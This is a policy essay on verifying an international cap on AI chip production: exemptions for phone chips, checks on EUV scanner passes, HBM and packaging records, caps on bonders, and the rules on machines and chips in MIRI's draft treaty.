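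Reversing the burden of proof will lead to some wrong verdicts, because some honest operators will fail to prove their case. It may also tempt inspectors to sell their approval. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Presumptions*, Bac and Bag compared presuming guilt with presuming innocence as ways to reduce official corruption. In their model, presuming innocence is the cheaper rule in more cases when enforcers and offenders can collude, except where the enforcement budget is limited or penalties are capped. A treaty among great powers would probably have both limits, so the result doesn't count strongly against presuming guilt. It is still a good reason to rotate inspectors and have a second team recheck some exemptions.

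### Why chipmakers would open their books

The incentive to disclose depends on the price of the allowance. Suppose AI companies would pay $500 million for the right to print a gigawatt of chips, which is 1 percent of Dylan Patel's estimate of the cost of a data center that size. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, the allowance for one scanner would cost about $143 million a year. By Patel's figures, one scanner can do the EUV work on about 30,000 wafers a year with 20 EUV layers each, so the allowance would add about $4,800 to the cost of a wafer. A wafer holds roughly 600 phone processors, so the added cost would be about $8 per phone. If AI companies would pay 5 percent of the data center's cost, it would be about $40 per phone.

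A phone company can avoid this charge if its chipmaker lets inspectors confirm what chips are on the wafers. Apple might pay $8 to keep an unreleased design away from foreign inspectors, but few companies would pay $40. The phone companies would then press TSMC to admit inspectors, which is more than they would do under a plain scanner cap.

A softer version of the rule also works. Hemous, Cicala and Olsen (2022) study it for a pollution tax in *Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument*, where the government knows total pollution but not how much each firm emits. A firm can prove its emissions and pay tax on those, or stay silent and pay a tax based on the average of the silent firms. The cleanest firms come forward first, which raises the average for the rest, so the next cleanest come forward too.

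Suppose four fabs of equal size devote 0, 10, 30 and 80 percent of their scanner time to AI. The average is 30 percent, so the two fabs below it gain by disclosing their shares. The average of the remaining two is then 55 percent, so the fab at 30 percent discloses too. The last fab is counted at 80 percent, its actual share, even though no fab was required to disclose.

This version needs a reliable figure for total AI output, which a scanner count doesn't provide. The stricter presumption doesn't need that figure, and it gives even the last fab a reason to disclose. But it penalizes bad records heavily. A fab that spends 10 percent of its time on AI but can't prove the share is that low would use up ten times as much of the allowance as it should.

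Under a scanner cap without exemptions, a fab gains nothing by printing a phone processor instead of an accelerator. A flat charge on each unit of oil and gas has the same fault, because the owner of a leaky well saves nothing by fixing it. Hemous and colleagues studied the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, where wells leak very different amounts of methane. They estimated that an extra flat charge would reduce emissions by about 4 percent, and a tax on directly measured methane by 80 percent.

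The paper's second case, steel that Brazil exports to rich countries, is less encouraging. A well-designed scheme of voluntary certificates would achieve nearly three quarters of the benefit of a global carbon tax. But if any exporter could join, the scheme would do slightly worse than an ordinary carbon tariff, because cleaner mills would sell to the countries with the tax while dirtier mills expanded to serve everyone else, which the paper calls backfilling. Similarly, if a chip agreement left out China, phone and car companies might move their orders from SMIC to inspected fabs, and SMIC could use the freed capacity to make Huawei's accelerators.

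Exemptions depend on proof that is hard to fake. A forged certificate brings the same reward as a true one, and an AI company could pay a chipmaker far more for a false exemption than a phone company would save with a legitimate one.

### When the cruder target is better

Economists have long debated whether to tax the harm itself or something easier to measure. Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, compare a tax on a factory's pollution with a tax on its output. They assume that output is free to observe and pollution is costly. In a chip agreement, scanner time corresponds to output and AI chips to pollution. The paper is about taxes, but negotiators of a cap must also choose which to measure.

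A tax on output alone is best when monitoring pollution is expensive enough, firms have few ways to pollute less except by producing less, and buyers have good substitutes for the product.

EUV scanners fail the second condition badly, because a fab can print fewer accelerators by loading a different mask, without losing any production time. They largely fail the third as well. A phone maker can sometimes use an older processor made without EUV, but the memory shortage suggests that many buyers of cheap phones would go without. The first condition depends more on politics than on technology. If China and the United States let inspectors see what their fabs print, an exemption is probably worthwhile. If either refuses, no amount of money will get that information, and a plain scanner cap may be the only cap they can enforce.

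Schmutzler and Goulder also find that a tax on pollution alone is usually not the best choice when monitoring costs money. In a comment on the paper, Franckx and Kampas (2003) show that, in a special case, the best policy always taxes both output and pollution and spends some money on monitoring. Firms declare their pollution only if somebody checks, and because checks are never perfect, a tax on output makes up for part of the error. Franckx and Kampas acknowledge that their result depends on how the fine for a false declaration works. For scanners, it suggests that the parties should exempt other chips but still limit the number of exempt scanners.

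Gasoline is a crude target for a tax on pollution. In the World Bank book *Taxing bads by taxing goods*, Eskeland and Devarajan (1996) call gasoline taxes presumptive charges, because the government taxes the fuel for the pollution it presumes the fuel will cause. A driver with a clean engine pays the same per litre as a driver with a dirty one, so they recommend combining the tax with rules that make cars cleaner. Together, the two measures come close to a tax on the exhaust gas itself, which no government could measure for every car. In *A Presumptive Pigovian Tax*, Eskeland (1994) calculated that the same cut in emissions in Mexico City would cost 24 percent more without the gasoline tax.

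An exemption for phone chips spares harmless users, which the gasoline tax does not do. *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* models this as a tax on all production, on the assumption that it is all dirty, with a refund for whatever turns out to be clean. With a bottle deposit, for example, the shop charges everyone and pays back those who return the bottle, so nobody has to catch people throwing bottles into a river. In the paper's models, the tax and refund together have the same effect as a tax on the pollution itself. But it takes more effort to verify that a wafer carries phone chips than to recognize a returned bottle.

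### Three forms of exemption

The parties could exempt whole factories, classes of chips, or hours of scanner time. Under any of these exemptions, a fab that already runs the right process can load the masks for an accelerator within minutes once they are ready. The exemptions differ mainly in how soon inspectors would notice the switch.

| What is exempt | What inspectors see | How quickly a line could switch to AI chips | Who pays |
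|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, watched at the gate | Wafers and chips leaving the site | The same day if accelerators use the same process, otherwise a year or more; inspectors notice when wafers reach the gate | Chipmakers, which have to keep AI production in separate fabs |
| Small dies with no HBM connection | The size and contacts of each die design, and samples of wafers | The same day for an unapproved die; years to design an accelerator from exempt dies | Chip designers, who need each design cleared |
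| Hours of scanner time | Which mask each scanner used and when, and samples of wafers | Minutes, but the record shows the change | Fab owners and ASML, for counters and records |

Inspectors would need the least access to an exempt factory. They could stay outside the production hall and check what leaves, as they did at missile plants under the INF Treaty. If a fab switched to making accelerators, the inspectors would see no sign of it for about three months, because the wafers would still be inside. That delay would do little harm if the inspectors could stop the wafers at the gate, unless the party then quit the agreement and kept them.

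The best candidates for exemption are factories that would take a long time to convert to making AI chips. A fab that makes ordinary PC memory can't print logic dies, and it can't finish HBM without the tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias. Inspectors could confirm in one visit that the fab had none of these tools, then watch for deliveries of them. The worst candidates are TSMC's advanced logic fabs, because phone processors and AI accelerators are often made on the same process. TSMC would have to confine all its AI orders to certain fabs. When phone sales dropped, it couldn't fill an exempt fab with orders from Nvidia, so some expensive machines would sit idle, and TSMC would presumably pass the cost on to its customers.

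An exemption for a class of chips would suit shared fabs better. The parties might exempt every die under, say, 150 square millimetres that has no connection for HBM. A phone processor covers about 100 square millimetres, and the logic die of an H100 covers more than 800. The HBM connection is also fairly easy to recognize, because each stack exchanges data over at least 1,024 lines, which end in a dense field of tiny contacts near the edge of the die. Inspectors could see these contacts under a microscope without learning what the circuits behind them do.

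They could also ask the chipmaker. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the few companies that fabricate advanced chips see much of each design, and that outside engineers can infer a chip's performance by taking a finished one apart. The chipmaker can answer quickly but has an interest in the answer, whereas outside engineers are independent but can't examine a finished chip until production has begun.

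MIRI's draft treaty gives a reason for caution about such tests. It says chip production is complicated to monitor because a chip's function and capabilities are hard to tell from the outside. For example, an accelerator split into eight small dies with graphics memory would pass as exempt. The treaty leaves the definitions to an unwritten annex.

Scher and Thiergart see a similar problem with exempting small data centers, since several with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. The parties could require that an exempt die design also lack fast links to other chips, which a phone processor doesn't need. They could also withdraw the exemption from any design that was used in large numbers in data centers. Withdrawing it would come too late for the first year's production but would make the workaround a poor investment.

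Each new chip design would need clearance before its first wafer is made. That would be a small expense for a company that sells 100 million copies of one processor, but a heavier burden for a startup that makes a few thousand specialized chips. A two-month delay could make either company miss a product launch. Before exempting graphics cards or server processors, negotiators would also need to know whether anyone could use them to break an AI agreement, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave to further research.

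The third form applies the exemption to scanner time. Each mask carries an identity code, and the scanner's log records which mask it used, when, and on how many wafers. Inspectors would keep a register recording only whether each mask is for an exempt chip. A sealed counter like the one for a cap on EUV passes could read the codes and report separate monthly totals for exempt and non-exempt chips.

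A fab could cheat by putting a phone chip's code on an accelerator's mask. Random checks of wafer pods would reveal this, because each exposure would hold one very large die where the register listed about eight phone processors. Inspectors would need to be able to follow wafers from the scanner to the pod, so this form of exemption requires people inside the fab as well as a counter.

Pollution regulators have considered a similar bargain. In *Regulating pollution with endogenous monitoring*, Millock, Sunding and Zilberman propose different taxes for firms that have installed a device to measure their emissions and firms that haven't. Likewise, a fab with a sealed counter would use up allowance only for the hours it spent making AI chips, while a fab without one would use it up for every hour. Fab owners could decide whether the counter was worth the intrusion. ASML would have to help build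 the counter and would want to be paid, and the treaty's inspectors would have to test it, since neither side could rely on a device the other had designed alone.

No fab has such a counter for this purpose, but little about it is unusual. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they make only authorized designs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that such inspections require some more research but no fundamentally new technology. This may understate the secrecy problem. Still, exempt hours seem best for shared logic fabs, and exempt factories for ordinary memory. A class exemption would be the easiest to write into a treaty, but it would give designers a reason to make AI chips that fit the exempt class.

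### How much AI could slip through

If the operators of the exempt scanners secretly spend part of their time on AI chips, the effect on the cap depends on how many exempt scanners there are:

AI output above the cap, in gigawatts a year = (diverted share × exempt scanners) / 3.5

Diverting 5 percent of the 244 exempt scanners' time to AI chips would be equivalent to adding about 12 scanners. These could make about 3.5 gigawatts of AI chips a year, which would bring the total to 17 percent above the 20 gigawatts that the cap allows. Diverting 1 percent would add about 0.7 gigawatts. The next table compares this case with a larger fleet and with a much stricter cap. All the figures are calculated from Patel's estimate, and the last two columns assume that the parties would tolerate a breach of at most 5 percent of the cap.

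| Scanners allowed for AI | Exempt scanners | Extra AI if 1% is diverted | Extra AI if 5% is diverted | Most that can be diverted | Pods to open at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (20 gigawatts) | 244 | 0.7 gigawatts | 3.5 gigawatts | 1.4% | about 210 |
| 70 (20 gigawatts) | 630 | 1.8 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts | 0.6% | about 540 |
| 7 (2 gigawatts) | 307 | 0.9 gigawatts | 4.4 gigawatts | 0.1% | about 2,600 |

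An exemption therefore brings back the need to monitor products, and a larger exempt pool requires tighter monitoring. If ASML built the fleet up to 700 scanners, as Patel forecasts for 2030, and AI still had only 70, diverting 5 percent of the exempt scanners to AI would exceed the cap by 45 percent. If AI were allowed only seven scanners, diverting 5 percent would more than triple AI output. Parties that most want to stop AI would therefore need the most accurate checks on exempt products such as phone chips.

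The last column gives the number of wafer pods that inspectors would have to open to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverted pod. Even 2,600 is small compared with the 290,000 or more pods that 244 exempt scanners would fill in a year. Choosing the pods at random would be harder than opening enough of them. Twelve scanners could all be in one fab, and if inspectors had no right to open pods there, they could not detect the diversion by opening pods at other fabs. A yearly sample of this size may also take a year to reveal the breach. To catch it within a month, inspectors would have to open that many pods every month.

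Diversion could also yield more AI chips than the formula implies. The figure of 3.5 scanners per gigawatt includes EUV work on memory, which accounts for nearly 40 percent of it. If a chipmaker diverted only logic scanners and took its memory from a stockpile, 12 scanners could print the logic dies for almost 6 gigawatts of AI chips.

A party that left the agreement could also use the exempt scanners to make AI chips. Under a plain cap of 70 scanners, the owners of the other 244 might dismantle them, but an exemption would keep them running, with trained crews and supplies. If all 244 switched to accelerators, they could in theory add about 70 gigawatts a year, though memory and packaging would hold the real figure well below that. The first extra wafers would be finished about three months after the switch. MIRI's draft treaty would let its executive council limit total annual production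 of AI chips so that nobody builds up spare capacity for a quick breakout, but that limit wouldn't cover capacity used to make phone chips.

The parties could freeze the exempt pool at 244 scanners, in line with Franckx and Kampas's advice to restrict both the harm and the output. The diversion problem would stop growing. Phone and PC makers would keep about as much scanner time as they had in 2026. They could still get more chips from that time as ASML made its machines faster, unless the parties limited the pool's total capacity instead of its number of machines. The phone and PC makers would object less to a freeze than to losing scanners to AI companies, but they would want the limit raised as their markets grew, and each increase would require more inspections.

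## Combining a scanner count with a limit on AI chips

If the parties exempt phone and PC chips from a scanner cap, inspectors have to watch hundreds of scanners that have nothing to do with AI. The parties could instead limit AI accelerators or their memory directly, leave other chips alone, and use what they know about chipmaking machines to check or enforce the limit. Four designs of this kind seem worth considering:

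| Design | What inspectors see | What leaks | Burden on other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner records check the chip declarations | EUV passes, declared wafers, HBM stacks, packages | Accelerators without HBM; chips printed with DUV scanners | Counters and paperwork |
| A scanner cap takes effect if a party refuses inspection | Deliveries and servicing of scanners | Chips and spare parts stockpiled before the refusal | None at first, then heavy |
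| A cap on machines that stack HBM or package accelerators | Sales by a few toolmakers | Hidden machines; new bonding methods | Small |
| Stricter rules for machines than for chips | Every transfer of a machine | Faster use of existing machines; chips a party already holds when it quits | Small or heavy, depending on how readily the parties approve new scanners |

### Checking declared wafers against EUV passes

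A material balance could track scanner time instead of silicon. Each chipmaker would declare how many wafers of each type it had finished and how many EUV layers each type has. Multiplying the two numbers for each type and adding up the results would give the number of passes the scanners should have made. Sealed counters on the scanners would record the actual number, and any difference would be unexplained scanner time.

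By Patel's figures, the 314 scanners in operation make about 186 million passes a year. If inspectors can match 98 percent of them to declared wafers, the other 2 percent come to 3.7 million passes. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, those could have printed nearly 2 gigawatts of AI chips. That would add 9 percent to AI output under a cap of 20 gigawatts and nearly double it under a cap of 2 gigawatts.

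The 2 percent figure is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published how closely a fab's passes match its finished wafers. Some mismatch would be legitimate, because fabs strip the film and expose a wafer again when a pattern comes out misaligned, and they print test wafers that never become chips. Inspectors would have to learn how much mismatch is normal at each fab before they could call a gap suspicious.

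They would also need counters, because a scanner's rated speed is a poor guide to how many passes it makes. If every scanner ran at a rated speed of 160 wafers an hour, the fleet could make 396 million passes a year. If it actually made 186 million, an inspector who relied on the ratings would have to account for 210 million passes that never happened, enough for 105 gigawatts of AI chips.

A fab could also overstate the number of layers. If it printed 100,000 phone wafers with 20 EUV layers each but declared 21, it would free 100,000 passes, enough for the logic on 5,000 accelerator wafers. With 60 dies per wafer and a yield of 70 percent, those wafers would provide 210,000 working dies, or about 0.2 gigawatts of chips like the H100. Counting the masks for each design would expose this, because every EUV layer needs its own mask.

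Public data is too imprecise for outsiders to do this check. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs supplied 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for chips shipped in 2025. At 20 passes per wafer, that range spans 6 million passes, or 3 gigawatts. Memory makers' passes are even less certain.

### Matching passes with memory and packages

Most hidden accelerators would need HBM and advanced packaging as well as logic dies. Inspectors can therefore compare three sets of records, and a cheat would have to falsify all of them. The records also differ in how much a small error could hide:

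Hidden AI output = unexplained share × declared AI output / AI's share of the total

If AI accounts for only a fifth of what a record covers, 2 percent of the total is 10 percent of AI's part. If AI accounts for nearly everything, 2 percent of the total is only slightly more than 2 percent of AI's part. AI takes nearly all HBM and advanced packaging but little advanced logic, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) confirms. For a declared output of 20 gigawatts, this gives:

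| Record | AI's share | AI output that a 2% gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | about 11% | 3.6 gigawatts |
| EUV passes | about 22% | 1.9 gigawatts |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | 80–85% | 0.5 gigawatts |
| HBM | over 90% | 0.4 gigawatts |

(The hidden output is arithmetic. The share of EUV passes comes from Patel's figures for 2026 and the other shares from Epoch AI's for 2025, so the comparison is rough.)

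Anyone hiding an accelerator with HBM would also have to hide its memory from the HBM records, so matching all three reduces the possible breach from 1.9 gigawatts to about 0.4. Matching helps even more under a strict cap. If the parties allowed only 2 gigawatts of AI chips a year, memory makers would produce far less HBM, and 2 percent of it would be enough for about 0.04 gigawatts of AI chips. The scanners would still make 186 million passes, mostly for phones and PCs, so a 2 percent gap in the scanner count could hide 1.9 gigawatts.

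The three records cover different stages of a chip's production. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies are fabricated about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. If output doubles every year, it grows by 11 percent in 8 weeks, so comparing this month's dies with this month's packages would falsely suggest a large diversion. Even a one-week error in the assumed delay would create a gap of 1.3 percent. Inspectors should follow numbered batches from one factory to the next instead of comparing monthly totals.

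Three checks are also not fully independent. TSMC both prints logic dies and packages them, Samsung does both and also makes HBM, and a government could order all the companies on its territory to cheat together. If each check had a 70 percent chance of exposing a breach and the chances were independent, at least one would expose it 97 percent of the time, but coordinated cheating would lower that figure. Records kept in different countries would be harder to falsify together.

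The pass count is the weakest of these checks for ordinary accelerators, but it covers accelerators without HBM, at least those printed with EUV, and can reveal undeclared dies about two months before anyone packages them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of MIRI's draft treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) claimed that about three fabs make all AI logic dies, though he called this speculative. If he is right, inspectors could watch the wafers in those three directly and would need the counters most in the other advanced fabs, where nobody is supposed to be printing AI chips.

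Koopmanschap and Barten suggest another reason to track machines as well as chips. If dangerous AI comes to need less compute, a secret fab could be smaller and simpler than it would need to be today, and a record of who owns chipmaking equipment would help inspectors find it.

The method fails for chips printed with DUV scanners. A Washington research group estimates that Chinese chipmakers have imported 343 immersion scanners from ASML since 2012, including 270 of the NXT:1980i (Tom's Hardware, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*). Tom's Hardware finds the total plausible but doubts some of the group's other numbers. If each scanner ran at half of its maximum speed, or 1.2 million passes a year, 2% of all their passes would be about 8 million. That is enough for 1.7 million of Huawei's dies, slightly more than the company hoped to make in all of 2026. Inspectors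 in China would have to rely on the HBM and packaging records, and on watching SMIC's advanced fabs directly.

### A scanner cap held in reserve

The parties could also limit AI chips for everyone and cap scanners only for a party that refuses inspection. If a party closed a fab to inspectors for, say, 60 days, ASML would stop delivering new scanners to that party, then stop upgrades, and finally withhold parts and engineers. Similarly, under the Iran deal, any one of the other parties could start a process to bring back UN sanctions.

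The threat deters a party only if it expects the others to carry it out, and doing so would also hurt the others. How much it would hurt them depends on which party refuses.

A threat against China would have to involve DUV scanners, since China apparently has no EUV scanners from ASML. Losing DUV deliveries and service would hurt China a good deal. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the company has held close to 100 percent of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026).

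Carrying out the threat would also cost ASML less than it once would have. China's share of the company's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Lost Chinese orders should also be easier to replace, because other customers are eager to book machines as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

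The threat would weaken over time, though. Even if never used, a reserve cap would give China a motive to develop its own machines, as export controls do, because Beijing would know that its fabs depended on a supplier that could cut them off.

The threat is much less credible when the American side refuses inspection. If Taiwan kept inspectors out of one of TSMC's fabs, the penalty would stop scanner deliveries to the company that makes nearly all advanced logic chips, including the processors in Apple's phones and much of the hardware in Western data centers. ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, enough to make almost 5 gigawatts of AI chips a year. American companies would lobby hard against such a costly penalty.

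The United States could also retaliate against ASML. According to Patel, two of the four main parts of an EUV scanner, the light source and the stage that holds the mask, come from America. China would want the penalty most but controls none of the four parts. It could only threaten to stop complying itself, and it could do that without a reserve cap.

The parties could make the threat more believable by making it smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI paper of November 2025 that contains the draft treaty, comes closest to a reserve cap. The treaty would halt AI chip production only at the individual facilities where inspectors can't track the chips. Closing one production line would harm the other parties much less than cutting off a whole country, so they are more likely to do it.

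But inspectors can't see whether a fab has stopped if it keeps them out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. These methods could show that a whole fab was idle, but not that it had switched from accelerators to making only phone processors, because both use the same machines and similar amounts of power. If the fab stays closed to inspectors, the only penalty the other parties can confirm is a full shutdown, which would also reduce the supply of chips for phones and PCs.

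The parties could also make the penalty automatic. Permission for ASML to deliver and service machines might expire every 90 days unless inspectors certified that they had access. The penalty would then take effect unless governments acted together to spare the party. But a dispute over an X-ray machine or a sick inspector could accidentally cut off the supply of chips, so the agreement would need a short period for settling such disputes. Smaller penalties for smaller refusals would also help. If a party closed a fab to inspectors, for example, counting all of that fab's scanner time against the party's AI allowance would penalize the refusal without stopping any machines.

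A party that planned to refuse could first stockpile HBM and spare parts for its scanners. Inspectors should therefore treat unusual orders for spare parts as a warning sign.

### Capping the machines that stack and package chips

Capping EUV scanners is a poor way to limit AI because they also print many chips for other uses. The machines that stack HBM do only that, and almost all of their output goes to AI. Most of them are thermo-compression bonders. A bonder picks up a thinned memory die, lines it up with the stack below, and presses it down under heat until the contacts join. A stack of 12 memory dies on a base die needs 12 of these bonds. Other bonders attach finished logic dies and HBM to their shared base.

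A few companies make these bonders. Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea had 71.2 percent of revenue from HBM bonders in the first nine months of 2025, SEMES had 13.1 percent, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics had 5.6 percent each, according to figures from the market research firm TechInsights reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025). The newspaper got the figures through Hanmi, which has a reason to publicize them. ASMPT, based in Singapore, describes itself as dominant in bonders that attach logic dies.

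Nobody seems to have published a count of the world's HBM bonders, but we can guess from the sales figures. Hanmi's share was worth $247.7 million, so the whole market was worth about $348 million over those nine months. According to TrendForce, the bonders that SK Hynix ordered in June 2026 cost roughly 3 billion won ($2 million) each. At that price, memory makers would have bought about 170 machines. Older models probably cost less, so the real number may be higher, and the total in use is likely to be at least several hundred. ASMPT alone claims to have installed more than 500 bonders of all kinds.

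If 1,000 HBM bonders supported 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, each would support about 20 megawatts. A party would need to hide 50 bonders to make the HBM for a gigawatt of chips a year. Micron ordered about that many at once in early 2025, according to TrendForce. Fifty bonders would cost about $100 million and could arrive by truck, a few at a time. They would be far easier to hide than three or four scanners, each of which needs several cargo planes and a team from ASML.

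They would also be easier to replace, since Chinese toolmakers could probably build a $2 million bonder long before a commercial EUV scanner. For now they may not need to, because foreign companies sell to China. Demand from Chinese memory makers contributed to the surge in Hanmi's overseas orders in 2025, and the company showed a bonder for packaging graphics processors with HBM at a trade fair in Shanghai in 2026 (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time*).

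A cap on today's bonders would also soon be out of date. The next method is hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly, without solder. TrendForce cites reports that Hanmi is building a factory for hybrid bonders and plans to have a hybrid bonder ready for HBM6 by the end of 2027, though it expects its current type to suffice for HBM4 and HBM5. An agreement would have to define a bonder by what it does and rate each model by how many bonds it can make in a year. Otherwise memory makers could replace slow bonders with fast ones, as missile builders once replaced single warheads with several.

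Packaging has a similar problem. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes how Intel is promoting its packaging method, EMIB, as an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. EMIB connects the dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon base. If a cap covered only the tools for CoWoS, customers would switch to Intel.

Packaging machines are also less concentrated than CoWoS itself, because TSMC outsources some of the work to other companies. ASMPT (2025) announced that a packaging company working with a leading foundry had ordered 15 bonders for AI chips. Some bonders are used to make other products, so capping them would burden a few unrelated buyers, though far fewer than capping scanners would.

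Tracking bonder sales as an early warning would therefore work better than capping bonders. If Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT and the other bonder makers reported every sale, inspectors would learn who was building HBM capacity before the first stacks appeared. They could then question a memory maker that bought 50 bonders while declaring flat production. Missing a few machines would also matter less in a sales register than under a cap, because inspectors could still check the HBM and packaging records.

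### Stricter rules for machines than for chips

MIRI's draft treaty limits chips and machines at the same time but is much stricter about machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set up an executive council, initially consisting of the United States and China, and a technical body to do the monitoring. Article VI sets these rules for transfers:

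| What changes hands | Within or between parties | To anyone outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorization and tracking |

Before approving equipment, the council would assess the risk of the buyer diverting it or leaving the agreement. The paper explains that AI chips typically last only a few years, while factories can produce chips for many years. The most worrying case in the paper is a country that joins, builds up its own supply chain under the agreement's protection and then withdraws.

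Patel's figures support this reasoning. A gigawatt of chips bought today may be obsolete in about five years, but chipmakers may still be using 2020 scanners in 2030. The 3.5 scanners that printed that gigawatt could print ten gigawatts of chips in ten years.

But chips are the more urgent danger when a party quits. The party can use its existing chips the same day, whereas wafers started after the withdrawal would take at least four months to become accelerators. Scanners also need parts and engineers, which ASML would presumably stop sending. The strict rule for machines therefore matters most over several years, especially if the party can maintain its machines alone.

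The draft relies on other rules to address the quicker danger. Parties would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site, where inspectors could monitor them and other parties could more easily disable them. The paper considers the objection that existing chips would let a party break out too fast, and concedes that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might lengthen the time needed to break out to a decade or more. It proposes the more permissive approach to preserve the benefits of current AI.

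The draft's optional limit on annual AI chip production would leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". If the council allowed a fifth of the 20.2 million AI chips in use to be replaced each year, factories would make about 4 million replacements a year. If they drew as much power as H100s, those chips would need about 4 gigawatts, a fifth of what American data centers were expected to add in 2026. Replacing old chips one for one with faster models would still increase total computing power.

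The rules on machines could turn into a scanner cap, because the annex that would classify EUV scanners is unwritten. These scanners print both AI chips and phone processors, so they could fall under the strict rule for AI equipment or the free rule for everything else. Under the free rule, a party could buy scanners for phone chips and switch them to accelerators after withdrawing. Under the strict rule, China could block every new scanner for Intel or TSMC, and the United States could block every one for SMIC. If the council deadlocked, no scanners could be added, and AI companies could take scanner time from phone and PC chips in the following years.

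The council could avoid this by approving new scanners in advance for any fab that accepted sealed pass counters and inspection of its wafers. Fabs that printed phone chips would then have a reason to let inspectors in, and chipmakers could expand without negotiating over each machine. A party could still convert those scanners to make AI chips after withdrawing, so the council might also limit how many it approved each year. It would come under pressure to set that limit high. Epoch AI mentions reports that large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV scanners.

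The paper says that monitoring AI chips would have little effect on other products because AI chips are "easily differentiated" by their large amounts of HBM and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Most current accelerators have both features, though the paper acknowledges that designs will change. Elsewhere, it says that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside. Both statements can be true, because an X-ray shows HBM, but an inspector needs the chip's design, or a laboratory that can take the chip apart, to find the multiplying circuits. Huawei has since begun to make large numbers of accelerators without HBM, so checking for HBM already misses an important product.

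If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved impossible, the paper's fallback is to ban all new AI chips. Smugglers would have fewer chips to divert, but the world would lose any benefits those chips might have brought. A ban would also spare inspectors from measuring yield or dividing an allowance among companies, and any accelerator made after the ban would prove a breach.

According to the paper, inspectors would still have to enter the factories to confirm that each made only other chips or had closed. The scanner records would be of limited help, because a 2 percent gap in the passes could hide nearly 2 gigawatts of AI chips when none were allowed. HBM would be a much better guide, because memory makers would have few lawful customers for it once AI companies had left the market. Inspectors could treat any large HBM line still running as a probable violation.
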